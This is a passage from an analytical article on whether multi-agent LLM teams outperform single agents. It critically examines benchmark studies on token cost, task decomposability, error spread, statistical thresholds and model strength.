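| HumanEval | 73.3% | 55,200 | 84.3% | 20,400 |

On four of the five benchmarks, the team was more accurate and used fewer tokens. The MATH baseline is weak because its step-by-step prompt scored only 16.4% with one answer, compared with 36.7% for a plain prompt.

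The teams also had better tools. One of their agents could use a search program to find the relevant passage, while the baselines had to read the whole document. On the coding tasks, the orchestrator could also call the test-and-repair agent. A single agent with the same search program and tests might close much of the gap.

The token counts exclude training, which used about 170 million tokens for one MBPP run. After training, a single attempt by the team scored 81.1% on MBPP with 5,100 tokens per problem, about 43,000 fewer than the vote. At that rate, the tokens saved would match those used in training after roughly 3,900 problems, while the MBPP test had only 333. Training could still be worthwhile for a company with a steady stream of similar tasks.

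A team's results can also differ in a later test. MAS-Orchestra beat repeated sampling by an average of 8.9 points in its developers' paper, but trailed it by 2.4 points in Jwalapuram and colleagues' study. The two papers used different tasks and models. They share some authors, so rivalry doesn't explain the difference.

### Tokens, dollars and time

"Equal cost" can mean an equal number of tokens or an equal price. The five-agent debate at the start of this comparison used as many tokens as 35 independent answers, but many of them were input tokens, which providers usually charge less for than output tokens. Suppose an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and the prompt and each answer have 1,000 tokens. One independent answer then costs as much as 6,000 input tokens. The agents in the debate read 55,000 tokens and write 15,000, which costs as much as 130,000 input tokens,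 or about 22 independent answers.

The 35 answers don't depend on one another, so the model can generate them all in parallel, in about the time a single answer takes. The debate needs three rounds in sequence, so it takes at least three times as long.

When a task divides well, a team can finish it faster than one agent, despite using more tokens. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its multi-agent research system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single research agent used about four times as many. The team's large lead over the single agent was therefore not measured at equal token use.

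But the multi-agent system's workers search at the same time. If five workers shared the tokens equally, each would process three quarters as many tokens as the single agent. The search would then take about three quarters of the single agent's time, plus the time the orchestrator needs to plan and combine the work. With ten workers sharing the same total, the search would take under 40% of the single agent's time.

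The price depends on which models do the work. In Cursor's SQLite project, the largest savings came from giving the routine work to a cheaper model. A team that uses cheaper models can use more tokens than a single strong agent and still cost less.

Giving a single research agent 3.75 times its usual tokens would make the comparison fair on token use, but the agent would take 3.75 times as long in one continuous run. None of the nine studies in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit held elapsed time equal, so they can't show whether one agent or several would do better under a deadline.

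## Whether the gains carry over between kinds of task

A team design that does well on one kind of task can do badly on another. Kim and colleagues ran the same four designs on six benchmarks. The best one raised the success rate on financial questions by 81% in relative terms, but all four did much worse than a single agent at planning in Minecraft. On the two coding benchmarks, no design was clearly better or worse than one agent. The study didn't include mathematics, but other experiments suggest that debate helps on hard competition problems, though it uses many times as much computation, and does almost nothing on easy ones.

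### The same teams on six benchmarks

The study covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an architecture and a benchmark. The five architectures are a single agent and four multi-agent topologies (independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid), which usually have three workers. The nine models range from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer generations have since replaced them. All systems had the same tools and task prompts.

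| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Best team | Relative change, worst to best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior analyst | 34.9% | Centralized, 63.1% | +57% to +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research in a document collection | 31.8% | Decentralized, 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench | Office jobs, such as email and scheduling | 62.9% | Decentralized, 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
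| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real code bases | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, which hides almost everything of interest.

Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations, so each agent in a team had fewer iterations than an agent working alone. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi rates the computation as only approximately matched, and Kim and colleagues' figures support this. A single agent could take ten steps, while a decentralized team had three agents each taking three steps in each of three rounds, or 27 in all. Centralized teams used about three times as many tokens per success as single agents. Extra computation may therefore explain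 part of the teams' gain in finance, but it can't explain why they did worse in Minecraft.

Communication also explains only part of the 28-percentage-point gain that centralized teams made in finance. Independent teams, whose agents never exchanged a message, scored about 55%, a gain of 20 points.

### Why finance splits well and crafting doesn't

In the paper's execution traces, a team given a finance question about a merger split the work among three workers. One analysed the news, another searched the companies' official filings, and the third assessed the effect on operations. No worker had to wait for another, and the orchestrator only had to combine their findings.

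In a Minecraft trace, the task was to make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into the crafting grid and made the wall. The centralized team assigned one worker to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third worker had anything useful to do.

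Longer crafting tasks are even harder to divide because every action changes the inventory. If one agent plans to turn some planks into sticks while another uses the same planks for a crafting table, the first agent has to discover that its plan no longer works and start again.

Kim and colleagues also gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1, and suggested that teams help below about 0.40 and do harm above it, but the score predicts this poorly. Teams had opposite effects on Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419), although their scores are almost the same. No team design beat a single agent on SWE-bench Verified, which scores only 0.255. The score also depends partly on how much teams had lost on each benchmark, so it isn't an independent prediction. Whether the parts of a task can be done in any order seems to matter much more than its overall complexity.

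### The cost of many tools

To look for more general rules, Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and several measures of coordination. One of these is efficiency,

$$E=\frac{S}{N/N_{\text{one}}},$$

where $S$ is the success rate, $N$ the number of turns the system takes and $N_{\text{one}}$ the number a single agent takes. A single agent averages 7.2 turns and has an efficiency of 0.466. Hybrid teams average 44.3 turns for a similar success rate, so their efficiency is only about 0.07.

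Kim and colleagues conclude that coordination hurts performance most on tasks with many tools. They reason, plausibly, that dividing a fixed budget among agents leaves each one less room to work with a large set of tools. In the equation, the product of efficiency and the number of tools has a coefficient of −0.096, with a p-value of 0.002 (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect).

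The evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests. The 260 configurations aren't independent observations, because those on the same benchmark resemble one another. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value rose to 0.205. Taken literally, the sign of the effect also means that more efficient systems do relatively worse as tools are added, which would count against the single agent, the most efficient system. The raw results don't show the pattern either. Decentralized teams did slightly better than one agent on Workbench, which has 16 tools, and the heaviest losses came on PlanCraft, which has four.

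### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known claim is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The threshold comes from two terms of the equation. With everything else held fixed, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040-0.236\,b,$$

where $b$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at $b=0.040/0.236\approx0.17$, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, more agents lower the predicted score.

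The position of the threshold is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the 0.236 estimate were exact, the effect could reach zero anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

The threshold may not exist. Allowing for the similarity of results within a benchmark raises the p-value of the 0.236 term from 0.004 to 0.105, which is not significant. Kim and colleagues still call saturation their most robust finding, because the single agent's score has a significant effect of its own. But that effect is positive, which means that teams tend to do well on the tasks where one agent does well. This is unsurprising and isn't evidence of diminishing returns. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), which extends the test to conversations with users, notes the same problem and adds that Kim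 and colleagues offer the threshold as a practical rule, not a universal law.

The coding benchmarks allow a more direct check. Kim and colleagues report that the threshold was right for 94% of the combinations of model and coding benchmark. If they compared the single agent with the best of the four teams, as the published scores suggest, the threshold could easily be right for weak models, because one of the teams would come first about 80% of the time even if all five systems were equally good. The table below avoids this problem by averaging the published scores of all four teams.

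| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Models | One agent, average | Four teams, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 45% or less | 3 | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Above 45% | 6 | 68.3% | 55.8% |
| Terminal-Bench | 45% or less | 7 | 27.1% | 26.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Above 45% | 2 | 60.0% | 46.9% |

Strong models scored about 13 percentage points lower in teams than alone on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Weak models gained 15 points on SWE-bench Verified but nothing on Terminal-Bench, so a low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that a team will help. Sorting models into strong and weak by their single-agent scores exaggerates these differences somewhat, because luck can easily raise or lower a score on 20 tasks.

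The coding results look much less dramatic as totals than as the percentages in the first table. On SWE-bench Verified, each architecture made 180 attempts, with nine models and 20 tasks. Single agents solved 94, hybrid teams 92 and independent teams 80. On Terminal-Bench, single agents solved 62 and the weakest design, centralized teams, solved 50. Even the largest gap on each benchmark is only about one and a half standard errors. So the study doesn't establish that teams are worse at coding on average, though it gives no reason to expect them to be better. CooperBench, where two agents had to build separate features, found a much clearer loss.

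### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized. In their January 2026 summary for Google, they attribute the difference to the orchestrator, which can catch a worker's mistake before it reaches the final answer.

The figure of 17.2 for independent teams comes from an analysis of the text in the execution traces, which follows mistakes through the agents' work. It doesn't mean that these teams give 17 times as many wrong answers. The paper's other measure divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's, and gives only about 1.1 to 1.3. On the first four benchmarks the researchers tested, independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Even a team that always failed would have a ratio of only $1/0.534$, or 1.87.

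The two measures can differ this much because a mistake may appear many times in a trace but affect only one answer, or affect an answer that would have been wrong anyway. In the fitted equation, the trace measure has no significant effect on success once the other coordination measures are included.

Checking seems to help, but by a more ordinary amount. Teams whose agents could check one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, and 31.4% fewer in finance, where numbers are easy to verify. Independent teams made 4.6% more errors than single agents and were the weakest team design on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench. But more communication also causes coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These affected 1.8% of cases in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

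### What the 87% figure means

Google's summary also says that the equation identifies the best architecture for 87% of "unseen task configurations", compared with 20% for random choice. The test was much narrower than deciding how to organize agents for a new job.

According to the latest version of the paper, the 87% comes from cross-validation within each domain. The researchers fitted the equation to some of the configurations and tested its predictions on the others, so the fit already included results from the same benchmarks. A simple rule, such as using a centralized team for finance and one agent for crafting, would probably do well on the same test. The 87% therefore shows that the ranking of architectures on a familiar benchmark is fairly predictable, but not that the equation can choose an architecture for a new kind of task.

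The equation is also not very accurate at predicting scores. The usual measure is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is an actual success rate, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average. A value of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average. On held-back configurations, $R^2$ was 0.513 in the earlier version, which had four benchmarks, and fell to 0.373 after the two coding benchmarks were added. Using a different measure of the models' ability raises it to 0.413. An equation with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents already reaches 0.360, so all the measures of coordination together add very little.

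Kim and colleagues also tried the equation on three newer models, using BrowseComp-Plus:

| Model | One agent | Best team | Hybrid team, predicted | Hybrid team, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 56% | 40% |

The equation predicted that the hybrid team would do best with each of the three models, but a centralized or decentralized team came first each time. The models have the same score for general ability, so the equation did not distinguish between them, even though a single GPT-5.2 agent scored about ten points higher than the other two. With all three models, the best team beat a single agent. The 14-point gains for the Gemini models are about two standard errors, and choosing the best of four teams makes them look somewhat larger than they are.

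### Mathematics

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) built teams of one to eight agents from a single model. The model wrote each agent's personality, beliefs and area of expertise. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, and each could read everything said before. The first agent then wrote the answer. The researchers kept the design simple to isolate the effect of adding agents.

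The teams did badly on mathematics and logic. With Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy on college-level abstract algebra fell from 52.9% with one agent to 25.5% with eight, and on formal logic from 58.8% to 25.5%. The same model working alone with an ordinary step-by-step prompt matched or beat the best team on algebra, and won by a wide margin on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The teams also used far more tokens, so the single agent's advantage can't have come from extra computation.

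One conversation shows what went wrong. Three agents had to find the zeros of

$$x^5+3x^3+x^2+2x$$

in $\mathbb{Z}_5$, where the only numbers are 0 to 4 and every result is replaced by its remainder on division by 5. It's enough to try all five numbers. One agent found that 0 works, and another correctly ruled out 1. In the next round, the second agent tried 2 but put it into $x^3+2x+1$, a different polynomial. Nobody noticed, and nobody tried 3 or 4. By the last round, another agent was also using the wrong polynomial, and the team answered that 0 was the only zero. But 4 works too, because $1024+192+16+8=1240$ is divisible by 5. A single agent working through the list could have made the same slip, but it wouldn't have had to rely on someone else to finish the list. A few lines of code would have solved the problem.

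Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy typically rises with the first few agents and then falls. To check that longer conversations weren't the cause, they added filler text so that every team had the same amount to read. With Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy on algebra was then 60.8% with two agents, 72.6% with four and 64.7% with eight. They tested only 17 questions per subject, three times each, so the drop from four agents to eight is four answers out of 51. The steep decline with Llama is convincing, but differences this small don't convincingly show that accuracy with Qwen rises and then falls.

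A better design might avoid the decline. When the same researchers tested AutoGen with Llama, accuracy on algebra peaked at 75% with four and five agents, then fell to 50% with six. Neither figure is possible with 17 questions or 51 answers, so some runs are probably missing. In earlier results they quote for AIME 2024, AutoGen and debate each solved six of 30 problems with Llama, and one agent solved five. With Qwen, each team solved five and one agent three. These gaps are far too small to show an advantage. The study is good evidence against unstructured discussion but not against every kind of team for mathematics, because all the models date from 2024 and the teams in the main experiment had no tools and took no vote.

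### Stronger models

If teams mainly make up for a model's weaknesses, better models should need them less. In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the gains reported for older models with the gains they measured using Gemini 2.0 Flash. Debate's gain on GSM8K fell from 8 percentage points to 0.8. On MBPP, the gain from pairing an analyst with a coder fell from 16 points to 1.2. MetaGPT's gain on HumanEval fell from the 19 points its developers reported to 3.

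Debate gained less on GSM8K with Gemini partly because a better model leaves less room for improvement. But it also removed a smaller share of the errors, 13% (0.8 of 6.2 percentage points) compared with 35% originally (8 of 23).

Some of the original gains may never have been as large as reported. Gao and colleagues also ran debate with a version of GPT-3.5, the model Du and colleagues had used. On 500 GSM8K problems, one agent solved 390 and the debating team solved 392. They couldn't reproduce the original gain from the analyst and coder either, and rewrote that team's prompts. So comparing old published gains with new measurements overstates how much difference better models have made.

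Comparing models within their own experiments is more reliable. The table shows how many problems one agent and a three-agent debate each solved, calculated from their case counts. The AIME problems are from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | GSM8K, of 500: one agent | Debate | AIME, of 60: one agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 390 | 392 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 8B | 423 | 423 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 70B | 457 | 458 | 4 | 10 |
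| GPT-4o | 452 | 450 | 8 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 466 | 464 | 10 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 469 | 473 | 15 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 53 | 55 |

Debate made no real difference on GSM8K with any model. On AIME, it helped little with the weakest models, most with mid-range models, and little with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had only seven problems left to solve. Across all seven models, only the debating team was right in 25 cases and only the single agent was right in one, a difference too large to be due to chance.

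This fits the idea that a team needs a model that finds the answer sometimes, but not nearly always. It also fits the exception in Jwalapuram and colleagues' tests, where teams beat a vote on very hard mathematics with GPT-5 but not with GPT-4o. But Gao and colleagues didn't compare debate with a vote. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on AIME, debate used about 20 times as many tokens as one answer, counting output tokens double, and a vote using that many tokens might have gained as much.

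Even a well-known framework can raise scores with one model or benchmark and lower them with another. MetaGPT raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on HumanEval but lowered GPT-4o's from 152 to 130 of the 164 problems. On DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems, GPT-4o solved 504 alone and 170 with MetaGPT. MetaGPT may be poorly suited to DS-1000 because it was designed to write whole programs, while these problems require filling in a few lines of existing code.

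Upgrading the model can improve results more than adding a team of agents. A single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent succeeded on 24 of the 30 programs in ProgramDev, while ChatDev had succeeded on 10 and MetaGPT on 11 in existing runs collected by Cemri and colleagues. Those runs used older models, so the comparison is unfair to the frameworks, but it reflects the choice a developer faces between building a team and waiting for a better model.

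It is less clear which agent should get the stronger model. In Kim and colleagues' tests on BrowseComp-Plus, centralized teams scored two to five points higher when the workers had the stronger model than when the orchestrator had it. This held with models from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but each gap could be chance. Cursor's SQLite project saved money by giving the workers the weaker model instead. A worker that searches for evidence may need a stronger model than one that writes code to a detailed plan.

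Teams may still help more recent models, but tests don't support using ever larger teams. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested systems of different sizes on 89 tasks, running each task three times. With GPT-5 mini, a single agent solved 38 tasks at least once, a medium-sized team solved 47 and a large team solved 39. The medium-sized team's nine extra tasks are not quite a clear gain, especially as every system solved fewer than half of its tasks consistently.

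The cost of a team doesn't always grow in proportion to its size. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) fitted a curve to published results for three team sizes and found that doubling the number of agents raised total output by about 65% on BrowseComp and 45% on SEC-Bench Pro, a security benchmark. Three sizes are too few to predict how a much larger team would behave.

Since the benefit depends so much on the problem, Gao and colleagues suggest trying one agent first and calling in the team only if it fails. If a single agent solves a share $p$ of the problems, the average cost is

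$$C_{\text{one}}+(1-p)\,C_{\text{team}}.$$

This saved 20% compared with always using the team on AIME, where Gemini 2.0 Flash solved a quarter of the problems alone, and 88% on GSM8K. But these tests used the benchmark's own answers to decide when the single agent had failed. A developer would need another reliable check, such as Lean for a formal proof or a good test suite for a program. Competition problems that ask only for a number usually have no such check.
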